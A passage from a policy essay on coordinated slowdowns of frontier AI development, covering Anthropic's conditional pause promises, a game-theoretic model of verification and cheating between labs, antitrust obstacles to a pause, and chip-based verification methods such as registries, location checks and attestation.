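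A wait of this kind works as a speed limit because it caps the number of times a year that a new model can help to build its successor. If the wait is *w* days, the most there can be is

365/*w*

generations a year, which is 26 for a 14-day wait, six for 60 days and four for 90. Developers still take months to produce a new frontier model, so the 14-day wait costs Anthropic fairly little today. It would start to matter if AI shortened the cycle to a few weeks. A 90-day wait would slow a developer much sooner, and no company is likely to accept that while its rivals are free to ignore it.

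In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that accompanied these steps, Amodei (2026) went further. He wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. But he also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely.

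Amodei added in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise doesn't depend on what rivals do, but it applies only if Anthropic changes its mind, which no outsider can verify. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Without the argument, readers can't tell what evidence would change Amodei's mind.

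Six days later, on 6 December, Amodei wrote on X that the American AI industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He put the chances of China joining at "very low", "but we should try". Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported the post as support for a pause, while Reuters stressed the restriction in its headline. Both readings are fair, since he supported a pause but opposed starting one without China.

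The November essay and the December post are more consistent than they seem. In December, Amodei had in mind a "truly global, verifiable pause", as quoted in The News International's *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). Such a pause would remove one of his objections, that authoritarian states would build AI first. It would still delay the benefits of AI, but he thought it could give researchers at least an extra year or two for safety and alignment. He also still thought it was unlikely to happen, which is largely what "infeasible" means.

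Amodei described a slower path that he found more realistic. Democracies would introduce controls, including export and security measures that hold China back, and China would limit its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party's power. Neither side would need to promise the other anything, so the slowdown could begin without verification. But it might not last, because neither side could tell whether the other was still going slowly.

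### What the statements can do before any agreement

Public statements can help even when they aren't binding, for example by creating what Schulman called *common knowledge*, where everyone knows something, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. If a research director at Google privately wants to slow down but assumes that OpenAI's leaders don't, and they assume the same about Google, neither side will propose an agreement, although both would accept one. After July, the director could see the name of OpenAI's chief scientist on the list, and would know that the chief scientist could see Google's names too.

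The statements also make it easier to justify spending on verification research, because few people will pay for tools to check an agreement that nobody seems to want. The tools have to exist before developers can have the option to slow down, and Harack and colleagues thought that developing ways to check what happens inside data centres would take five years of serious effort. If developers might want to slow down in 2027 or 2028, starting the research only when they decide to would be much too late.

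Governments also gain a partner, since they would need a developer willing to open a data centre and its records to test an AI inspection. The chemical industry gave this kind of help with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments could try this now with Anthropic's evaluators and its 14-day wait, which are small enough for a test.

How much these statements help depends on whether rivals and governments believe them. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, saying their calls would otherwise look like an attempt to capture the regulators. Anthropic's delays in November partly meet that challenge, but only for Anthropic.

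### Who has not joined

No Chinese developer has made a comparable promise. Berkowitz wrote in September that nothing similar was happening in China. Most of the people who signed the July statement worked for American companies, and the chief executives who replied to Amodei all run Western ones. Meta's chief scientist signed the statement, but Berkowitz's account of 12 September includes no reply from Meta's chief executive.

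This is a serious gap, because Anthropic's June conditions require labs in several countries and Amodei's December condition names China. Some Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, and nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. Such a developer could still agree to slow down work on its next model, but it couldn't slow down other people's use of the models it has already released.

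Some Chinese researchers feel the same pressure. On 13 September Liu Shengyu, who works at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, wrote that if he slacked off or deliberately held up training, other companies' models would still advance and end his career. He concluded that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too" (translated in Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). The American signatories describe their position in nearly the same way, but Liu wants a different remedy. He thinks developers should supply the most advanced AI to everyone, openly and cheaply, and he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to do it.

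## Whether conditional promises can become a stable and lawful agreement

Anthropic expects to slow down if its rivals verifiably do the same, and senior people at several of those rivals want the option too. For these promises to become a stable agreement, the companies have to mean what they say, verification has to be available and make keeping the promise more attractive than breaking it, and competition law has to let rivals agree to hold back their products. A failure on any one of these could prevent an agreement or break it up.

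### Whether the companies mean it

The timing of Anthropic's June proposal made people suspicious. Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) points out that the company published the proposal days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public. Critics had long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by warning how dangerous they are. Investors might well want shares in a company whose technology is so powerful that the world may need to slow it down.

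Karpf (2026) adds in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one. The company had made a profit for two quarters running and boasted of a potential market of $30 trillion. A shorter piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), notes that Amodei was very concerned about AI but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Karpf argues that the company's financial interests conflict with its chief executive's moral concerns, so the public can't rely on the industry to restrain itself. This charge is harder to answer than one of hype because it would apply even to a completely honest chief executive.

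Other critics think the leading developers want protection from smaller ones. Amodei wants the federal government to be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that only rich companies could afford such tests, and that restrictions on open models would hurt small firms. It quotes a French technologist who summarizes Amodei's position as a plea for legislators to ban his competition.

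Some US officials are suspicious too. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking exemptions from antitrust law, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. David Sacks showed the same suspicion when he dared companies to slow down without waiting for the government.

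Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei replied to Sacks and other critics in August that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that disadvantage frontier companies. Some rules do work this way. California's act covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, one such training run on H100s would cost about $140 million, so most start-ups would never reach the threshold. This is a decent answer to the charge that regulation hurts small firms. But the threshold doesn't help a large company that wants to publish its models' weights, and a uniform slowdown would still favour whoever was ahead when it began.

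Ferguson's objection is weaker than it sounds. If a company expects Congress to take years to pass a safety law, it might reasonably ask for both the law and permission to coordinate in the meantime. But a company that wanted less competition might make the same requests, so they are poor evidence of either motive.

On publicity, Anthropic can point to things it has done at its own expense. Amodei wrote in November that the company had repeatedly "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. After the share offering, it put off its next training run, and by then the announcement could no longer help sell the new shares. But a critic could say that Anthropic waited until it had the money before doing anything expensive.

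### What conduct would settle it

A promise is better evidence of sincerity when an insincere company would lose a lot by making it. A company risks almost nothing by saying "we would slow down if everyone else did" as long as nobody can verify that everyone else has slowed down.

A company can fail Sacks's dare and still be sincere. If it believes a rival would take its place, it has good reason not to slow down alone, however much it wants everyone to slow down together. Passing the dare is more informative, because an insincere company would not want to give up six weeks of training.

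Some other conduct would be easier to interpret:

- The company says in advance what would make it slow down, in terms that an outsider can measure. Anthropic's June statement left this open.
- It admits evaluators whom it can't dismiss and whose findings it can't redact. Anthropic has let METR's staff in but kept some power to redact.
- It pays for verification tools now and lets others test them on its own data centres.
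- It supports rules that would cost it more than its rivals, and goes on supporting them when they look likely to pass.
- It keeps to a slowdown after a rival releases a better model.

If a company's promise were empty, one would expect the company to keep changing its conditions so that they were never met. For example, after a rival agreed to inspections, the company might say that the inspections weren't strict enough or that another developer also had to join.

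Karpf objects to Amodei's comparison of evaluators with bank supervisors, arguing that supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who finds that Anthropic has broken a promise can publish the finding, subject to redactions, and resign. That would somewhat deter a company that markets itself on safety, but much less than government penalties deter a bank.

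Nobody outside the companies can know their motives for certain, but an agreement might work without that knowledge. Many people pay their taxes reluctantly, for example. How sincere the companies must be depends on how likely a cheater is to be caught and what the consequences are.

### An example with two labs

Axios described the developers' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does better if all cooperate but each has a reason not to. Suppose two labs, A and B, have promised each other to slow down. Each can keep the promise or race in secret. The numbers below are invented, and a higher number means a result the lab prefers.

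| | B slows | B races in secret |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races in secret | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Without verification, A does better by racing, whatever B does. If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both slowed.

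Now suppose a verifier catches a secret racer with probability *d*. If the racer is caught, the agreement ends and both labs go back to racing, where each gets 1. This threat is believable because the victim gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back alone, and no court has to enforce it.

If B is faithful, A can expect to get

4(1 − *d*) + 1 × *d* = 4 − 3*d*

from cheating, and 3 from keeping its promise. Cheating stops paying when 4 − 3*d* is less than 3, which means when *d* exceeds one third. The figure is this low because a cheater who gets away with it gains only 1, while one who is caught loses 2.

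But A doesn't know that B is faithful. Let *q* be the probability that it is. If A slows, it gets 3 from a faithful B. From a cheating B, it gets 1 if the verifier catches B and 0 otherwise, which averages *d*. If A races, it gets 4 − 3*d* against a faithful B and 1 against a cheating one. So slowing is better when

3*q* + *d*(1 − *q*) > (4 − 3*d*)*q* + (1 − *q*)

which simplifies to

*q* > (1 − *d*)/(2*d*).

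| Chance of detection | How likely B must be to keep its promise before A should slow |
|---|---|
| 33.3 percent or less | Slowing is never the better choice |
| 40 percent | More than 75 percent |
| 50 percent | More than 50 percent |
| 80 percent | More than 12.5 percent |
| 90 percent | More than 5.6 percent |

Better verification can therefore make up for a lot of distrust. If verification has an 80 percent chance of detecting cheating, A should slow down even if it thinks B will probably cheat. Three independent layers of checking, each with a 50 percent chance of detection, would together have an 87.5 percent chance. A should then slow down if it thinks there is at least about a 7 percent chance that B is faithful.

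Trust can't make up for very weak verification. If the chance of detection is below one third, A gains by cheating even when it is certain that B will keep its word. Good verification doesn't guarantee cooperation either, because even with an 80 percent chance of detection, two labs will both race if each is sure the other will. Public promises can help by giving each lab some reason to think the other might keep its word, and with good verification, a little confidence in each other is enough for them to cooperate.

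The example also shows how much sincerity matters. A lab that cares less about safety might value a joint slowdown at only *s* instead of 3. It will then keep its promise to a partner that does the same if *d* exceeds (4 − *s*)/3, which is 67 percent when *s* is 2 and 83 percent when *s* is 1.5. So a half-hearted lab could still keep to an agreement if verification is strong. But if *s* is 1 or less, the lab gains nothing from a joint slowdown, and even certain detection won't make it want to comply.

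Penalties make verification easier. If a cheater who is caught also loses an amount *f*, the threshold falls from one third to 1/(3 + *f*), or 20 percent for a penalty of 2. This calculation illustrates Karpf's point about banks.

### What the example leaves out

In the example, the verifier catches a cheater before the cheater has gained anything. Suppose instead that it takes a fraction *t* of the agreement's term to catch one. The cheater gets 4 for that part of the term and 1 for the rest, so cheating on a faithful partner stops paying only when

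*d*(1 − *t*) > 1/3.

If cheaters are caught halfway through the agreement's term, the chance of detection has to exceed 67 percent to deter them. If detection takes more than two thirds of the term, even certain detection isn't enough. For example, if two labs agree to a four-month pause and the verifier discovers a secret hundred-day training run only when it finishes, the prospect of being caught that late won't deter either lab.

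A longer agreement can help, since a cheater then gives up more years of cooperation. But the gain from cheating may also be larger than 4. When AI helps to build better AI, a lab with a secret head start could keep extending it, and its rivals might never catch up. If an undetected breach were worth 10 instead of 4, the chance of detection would have to exceed 78 percent.

There are also more than two labs. Suppose A has four rivals, and one cheater among them would hurt A as much as B did in the example. At 50 percent detection, A needs a better than even chance that all four will keep their promises. If the four decide independently, each has to be at least 84 percent likely to do so. At 80 percent detection the figure is 59 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for a single rival.

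The two labs in the example start out even, but real labs may have unreleased models that their rivals don't know about. A lab with a hidden lead has less to fear from open racing. If it would get 2 from a race instead of 1, deterring it from cheating takes a 50 percent chance of detection instead of the usual one third, and its rival won't know that one third is too low. The leader might also join a slowdown only because it stops others from catching up.

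*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 Centre for the Governance of AI paper by Alaga and Schuett, describes several ways to abuse a pause that begins when a model fails a safety test. A leading developer could trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its competitors, and a developer that has fallen behind could do the same to catch up. As with a limit on loss, developers could also save up better algorithms for when the pause ends, without breaking the rule.

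Verifiers will also sometimes accuse an honest lab. Let *e* be the chance that a false alarm ends an agreement between two labs that are keeping it. Keeping the promise is then worth 3 − 2*e*, and the chance of detection has to exceed (1 + 2*e*)/3 to deter cheating. A 10 percent rate of false alarms raises that threshold from 33 to 40 percent. The rate could be higher for a limit on the pace of progress, because METR's estimates for Anthropic varied widely with the method of analysis.

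Investors may also put pressure on the labs. Axios reports that roughly 40 percent of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI. Alaga and Schuett think developers could manage this pressure if all the leading ones paused together, since investors would have nowhere better to put their money. That seems right for investors who want to own a leading AI developer, though they could buy something else.

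### What American antitrust law forbids

The two-lab example has the same structure as a price-fixing cartel, with "slow" corresponding to "keep prices high" and "race in secret" to "offer secret discounts". Two firms in a cartel both profit from high prices, but each is tempted to undercut the other, so they need a way to catch cheats. Antitrust law aims to stop such arrangements because customers benefit when the firms fail to cooperate.

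A pause is supposed to benefit the public, but whether developers could use this as a defence depends on how courts treat agreements between competitors.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Since almost any contract restrains somebody, courts usually apply the *rule of reason*, weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms case by case. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal *per se*, or automatically. In those cases, the court asks only whether the defendants made such an agreement, and does not consider their reasons for it.

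Agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output are normally treated as automatically illegal. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a coordinated pause could be treated the same way, because it is formally an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

The classification isn't certain. Felstead quotes the Supreme Court's warning about output limits from *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case about television rights to college football. The NCAA, the sports association that had limited the broadcasts, lost, but the Court applied the rule of reason because a sports league can't exist unless the teams agree on some things. AI developers would struggle to make the same argument because they have sold competing models for years without any such agreement.

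Even under the rule of reason, a court might not count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that engineers who competed on price would do worse work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence as "a frontal assault" on the policy behind the Sherman Act.

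Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, so the Court didn't need to decide whether cheap engineering was dangerous, and the defendants could not argue that competition is harmful in their industry. Unfortunately, AI companies would be making the same kind of argument if they said they had to slow down because racing is dangerous.

Felstead sees some merit in the reply that frontier AI is different. Its risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who aren't party to any sale, so a court might be more lenient toward a pause that is triggered by independent tests and monitored. But a company's lawyers have to consider the cost of losing, or even of winning after years in court. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. Customers can bring class actions, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government does not.

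A global developer also has to satisfy other countries' laws. Alaga and Schuett note that Article 101 of the European Union's main treaty prohibits companies from making agreements that restrict competition, and that a joint commitment to pause could violate it.

### Four versions of a coordinated pause

How exposed a pause is depends on its design. Alaga and Schuett's scheme has five steps:

1. Someone tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
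2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers receive a warning and also stop work on similar models.
4. The developer or an outside auditor finds out why the model failed, and the developer adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models reach a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the threshold that triggered the pause.

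Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The disagreement is about who makes them pause, and Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a pausing scheme. The last column of the table follows Felstead's analysis.

| Version | Why developers would pause | Who checks | Antitrust exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
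| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure, after developers publish their test results | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers | Low, if each developer decides alone |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between the developers | The developers, with penalties for breach | High; a court could find it automatically illegal |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, whose findings can stop all of them | The auditor | Medium, because one firm's failure still restricts the others |
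| Required pausing | A law | A regulator | Little, because the developers are obeying the law |

Voluntary pausing is the legally safest of the versions that need no new law, because section 1 requires an agreement and a company that decides on its own to pause hasn't made one. Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers make independent commitments and avoid discussing them with one another. This is hard to do with a conditional promise, which depends on what rivals do. If one company publicly offers to slow down on certain terms and another publicly accepts them, a plaintiff could argue that the two have agreed, even without a contract.

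Alaga and Schuett prefer any of the other three versions to this one. Public pressure fades, and a developer that runs its own tests can design them so that its models pass.

A pausing agreement would bind the developers more firmly, but perhaps not firmly enough. Courts often order a party that breaks a contract to pay damages instead of doing what it promised, so a developer could choose to pay the penalty and continue development. Alaga and Schuett suggest making this prohibitively expensive with large penalties tied to revenue. Cloud companies could also write into their terms of service that customers lose access to chips during a pause.

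Alaga and Schuett prefer the mutual auditor among the options available soon. The auditor would run the same tests on every developer's models, and its access to the models would let it detect at least some breaches. This arrangement might seem to avoid the antitrust problem, since no developer signs anything with a competitor. They suggest that developers could get the same protection by promising an industry body, such as the Frontier Model Forum, that they would pause, though they say they are not antitrust experts.

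Felstead is less confident, and probably right to be. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI each sign a contract under which a failed test at either company stops work at both. The contracts are separate, but neither company would sign without expecting the other to. A court that looks at their combined effect will see two competitors jointly limiting their output.

### How verification can prove the case against a pause

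Firms in an ordinary cartel hide their agreement, so plaintiffs have to piece it together from meetings and suspicious prices. With a verified pause, plaintiffs would have most of what they need in writing, including a commitment to stop, a record of who warned whom, inspection reports and a list of penalties for cheating. If an auditor's log recorded that company A's model failed a test on 3 March, that the auditor told company B the same afternoon, and that B stopped a training run on 4 March, B would find it hard to claim that it had acted independently.

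The features that would make a pause work would also establish that an agreement exists, a problem Felstead calls "the real quagmire". The companies could reduce the legal risk by removing the notices, inspections and penalties, but developers would then have less reason to keep the agreement. The chance of detecting a cheat would also fall, perhaps below the one third that even a trusting lab needs in the two-lab example.

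The evaluators now working inside Anthropic shouldn't cause this problem by themselves, because Anthropic invited them independently and remains free to train what it likes. The risk would grow if the same evaluators also worked at OpenAI and both companies promised to act on what they found at either one, an arrangement much like a mutual auditor. Developers could build verification tools together at lower risk, since a tool that could check a pause doesn't limit anyone's output until someone agrees to pause.

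### Guidance, exemption or a legal duty

The quickest remedy is for the antitrust agencies to say what they would allow. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They later opened a joint public inquiry into new guidelines, and several respondents asked for protection for AI safety work. The inquiry was still under way when Felstead wrote in June 2026. In mid-November, antitrust experts were still asking for guidance on the subject in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which suggests that the agencies had not yet provided enough.

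The Chamber, a business lobby, published the experts' answers without their names. Most opposed an exemption from antitrust law but thought guidance would help. Several mentioned *business review letters*, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it would challenge a specific plan. One thought a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety under existing law. Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

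These routes look adequate for companies to share test methods or warn each other about a security flaw, but they are less adequate for a pause. Federal guidance doesn't stop a state attorney general or a customer from suing, and a new administration can withdraw it. One of the Chamber's experts also doubted that the agencies can legally weigh safety against competition at all after *Professional Engineers*, and feared that if they did, they would start weighing other social goals too.

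Congress could give more protection through an antitrust exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, and that the administration criticised the request. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse", while Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

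An amendment that Representative Bob Latta proposed in the House in June shows what an exemption for a pause might involve. Under Latta (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, companies could exchange information and assistance in order to coordinate delays or limits on AI training, development or release. They would have to:

- act to reduce a listed risk, such as AI that helps to build weapons, escapes human control or dangerously improves itself;
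- tell the Attorney General and the FTC in writing beforehand which risk they have in mind and what they plan to restrict;
- use the shared information for other purposes only to an insubstantial extent;
- prove in court, if someone sues, that they acted in good faith and exclusively for safety.

The last of these brings back the debate about sincerity, because a company that had just sold shares, or that led the market when the pause began, would have to convince a judge that safety was its only purpose. The exemption would also not apply if the Attorney General or the FTC decided that the companies weren't acting in good faith, and the FTC's chair has already expressed doubts. A cautious lawyer might also ask whether a right to exchange information to coordinate a delay covers the agreement to delay itself, though the required notice of a "proposed coordinated delay" suggests that it was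 meant to.

Such an exemption would help a group of companies that were confident of their motives and had a sympathetic government, but it would not make them keep the agreement. One of the Chamber's experts warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, which is a good reason for the strict conditions.

A legal duty to pause would address more of the problem. Felstead argues that the antitrust problem would largely disappear if a statute required developers to stop when a model crossed a defined threshold, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. The statute could also set penalties large enough to deter cheating, so developers' motives would not matter much. Alaga and Schuett expect this version to achieve the highest compliance, and it is the only one of the four in which an elected government takes part in the decision.

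In June, Felstead saw no sign that such a law was imminent. In September the White House reached an accord with AI companies. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei's outline for legislation in November did include speed limits. The bills already in Congress would let the government block dangerous models, but they would not require every developer to stop when one model fails.

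The law would also be difficult to write. Congress would have to define "frontier model" and "dangerous capability" in ways that stay useful for more than a year or two, while developers lobbied for weaker definitions. Alaga and Schuett also worry that a government friendly to the industry might expect its regulator not to enforce the pause.

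## What chip companies could contribute to verification

Someone has to be able to detect violations, whether developers slow down under a contract or a law. Developers and data-centre operators could leave things out of their records, but chip companies could supply separate evidence from their sales and from the chips themselves.

### Why people compare chips with uranium

Under most proposals for an "IAEA for AI", inspectors would count AI chips. Like enriched uranium, advanced chips are expensive and come from a few producers, and a serious project needs a large quantity of them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for tracking exported chips, estimates that smugglers took 140,000 chips worth $5–7 billion into China in 2024, or about $36,000 to $50,000 a chip. At those prices, the 29,000 chips that could perform 10²⁶ operations in a hundred days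 would cost between $1.0 billion and $1.5 billion.

In one way, chips are easier to account for than plutonium, which inspectors have to weigh and sample. Every chip is a separate object with a serial number and, in recent models, its own cryptographic key.

AI chips are harder to detect at a border than nuclear material. Detectors can pick up radioactive material, but a crate of chips looks like any other electronics. It is also harder to tell civilian uses of chips from forbidden ones. Uranium reactor fuel needs further enrichment before it will work in a bomb, whereas a chip can run a climate model and then help train a forbidden AI model without any physical change.

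Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so AI inspectors would have to worry about smaller and smaller stocks of chips, whereas the IAEA can keep its threshold of 8 kg of plutonium for decades. Anyone with a credit card can also rent a chip on another continent and use it over the internet, which is impossible with plutonium.

### Sales records and serial numbers

Sales records already exist, but they get worse as a chip changes hands. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how Nvidia sells some chips directly to their users and others through server builders, such as Dell and Super Micro, or through distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. An auditor could trace a random sample of chips through invoices and shipping papers, but Avellar and Grunewald rate this check low for effectiveness, partly because people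 can forge documents. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China, some through Southeast Asia.

A *chip registry* would list every chip's serial number from the factory onwards, with its current owner and registered location. If all the manufacturers took part, the registry would show how many chips exist and who is supposed to have them, but not whether the registered owners still have them.

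Avellar and Grunewald suggest testing this with random return requests. The US agency that enforces export controls would pick serial numbers from the registry and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office. If an owner had smuggled away 5 percent of its chips, 59 random requests would have a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁹) of including at least one of them. The disruption would be small, since one computing centre already replaces about nine in every 2,000 chips each year because of faults.

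Inspectors can't rely on serial numbers alone. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that three men affiliated with Super Micro had conspired to smuggle servers to China and put dummies with serial-number stickers in their place for inspectors to find. An inspector can guard against this by switching on some of the chips and checking their identities through their cryptographic keys.

### Location verification

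*Location verification* is a way to confirm where a chip is, ideally without a visit. GPS is unsuitable because its signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, and researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment, according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. IAPS, a think tank, recommends timing the chip's replies to a *landmark*, a trusted server in a known place:

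1. The landmark sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature and how long the reply took.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives *t* milliseconds after the landmark sent the number, the signal had at most *t*/2 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip can be no farther away than

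*D* = 200 × *t*/2 = 100*t* km.

A reply within 5 milliseconds therefore means the chip is within about 500 km. It will usually be much closer, because cables don't run in straight lines and network equipment adds delays.

IAPS gives an example using real network timings, in which a Japanese company installs a chip in Tokyo and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. The signal takes 4.7 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 933 km of Osaka and almost certainly not in China. If the company resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the signal takes 24.2 milliseconds each way. The chip could then be anywhere within 4,848 km of Osaka, which gives an investigator a reason to ask about it.

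The owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply or routing it indirectly, but can't make it seem nearer than it is, because no signal travels faster than light. A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one is weak evidence of where it is. The verifier should treat slow replies as failures, so that an owner gains nothing by adding delay.

But light travels faster through air than through glass. A signal sent by radio or laser could cover nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a 5-millisecond reply proves only that the chip is within 750 km. With this limit, the circle around Osaka grows to 1,400 km and reaches China, so the honest owner in Tokyo fails the test. IAPS thinks false alarms of this kind might occur in more than half of cases. Landmarks closer to the chips would help.

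Showing that a chip is not in a particular country is easier than finding its exact position. Finding the position requires combining timings from several landmarks, and a cheater can distort the result by delaying some replies more than others. IAPS cites research in which attackers who controlled a third of the landmarks moved a device's apparent location by about 700 km.

The verifier of an AI agreement might want to know that a chip is still at its declared data centre. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that a landmark very close to a chip can locate it much more precisely. It also proposes a secure device that could prove it was in a permitted area without revealing its exact location, which would help if the site were secret.

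### Why a copied key defeats the check

The landmark measures the distance to whatever device holds the key. If the owner in Tokyo copied the chip's key into a cheap decoy, the decoy could answer the landmark on time while the real chip worked in Shanghai. A decoy without the key would have to forward the random number to Shanghai and wait for the answer, and the landmark would detect the delay.

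Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that Nvidia's current protections aren't designed to withstand advanced attacks by someone who has the chip in a laboratory. Such an attacker could extract the chip's key with an ion beam or a laser microscope. But each chip has a different key, so a smuggler who wanted 29,000 chips would have to do this 29,000 times. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats physical attacks on thousands of chips as economically implausible even for a state, and a back door inserted into a whole production run as a greater concern.

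Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by tiny differences that arise in manufacturing. Their program makes different parts of a chip race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they finish acts as a fingerprint. In tests on 24 Nvidia H200 chips, the program matched 98.8 percent of single runs to the right chip, and 100 percent when the researchers used the better of two attempts.

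However, a fingerprint takes much longer to produce than a signature: each run took about 2.9 seconds. If a cheat found a way to run the program 1 percent faster, that would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 2,900 km. Tee and Happel recognise this danger and call for more testing, including of whether fingerprints change with a chip's age and temperature.

Location verification with ordinary keys is already fairly close to routine use. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Researchers have demonstrated a simple version on H100s. The Decoder reports that Nvidia has built software that estimates which country a chip is in from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia told *neoclouds* (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside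 the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence service to show where their chips are (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*).

These checks work only when a chip is installed and online, so they can't track it through a port or a warehouse. A data centre that stays off the internet for security reasons would need inspections instead.

### Signed reports of a chip's state

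With *attestation*, a chip reports which firmware and settings it is using and signs the report with its key. Nvidia says that in Fleet Intelligence, its servers compare these reports with the values expected from an unaltered chip and return a pass or a fail. Owners can run the check daily or on demand.

Passing this check is good evidence that the chip is genuine and that nobody has changed its firmware. The check doesn't show where the chip is, as *5G CATS* (2026) points out, or what the chip has been computing. But other checks depend on this one, because altered firmware might sign a false record of the chip's work.

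Fleet Intelligence also collects figures on power, temperature and how busy each chip is. A verifier could check a developer's declarations against the hours each chip was busy. However, Nvidia describes signatures only for the integrity check. The owner controls the computer that collects the other figures, so the owner might be able to falsify them.

Attestation is harder to use between rivals because it requires trusting the chip's designer. A Chinese developer would rely on an American company to make the keys, write the firmware and decide what counts as unaltered. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe problems for on-chip verification. They propose open designs for the security features, and research into ways to scan finished chips to check that they match their published designs.

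### Records of what a chip computed

A developer could leave a whole training run out of its log. If the chips kept their own records, the developer would have to tamper with those too.

The simplest record a chip could keep is a count of its operations. H100s already have counters for this, but engineers designed them for debugging, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* ranks them as the weakest option against someone determined to cheat. It describes two stronger designs. One spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100. The other puts the AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a separate processor that monitors everything going in or out. A single case is easier to protect, but nobody has published an estimate of how much the monitoring would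 slow the chip.

Even a perfect count of a chip's operations wouldn't show what they were for. The chip could also periodically save fingerprints of the model weights in its memory. Inspectors would collect these from a random sample of chips and check whether the weights came from declared training runs.

With a complete registry, such records would come close to the material accounts that nuclear inspectors use. They would be much more useful than location checks for verifying a cap on training, but they are much further off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and another four years before enough of the world's chips have the feature.

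### Limits on use without a licence

Chip companies could build chips that need a current licence to work normally. An authority would sign a digital licence for a certain period or number of operations, and the chip would stop or slow down when the licence ran out. One proposal would cut an unlicensed chip to 1 percent of its normal performance. Intel has already used the basic idea commercially, selling processors with features that customers pay to unlock.

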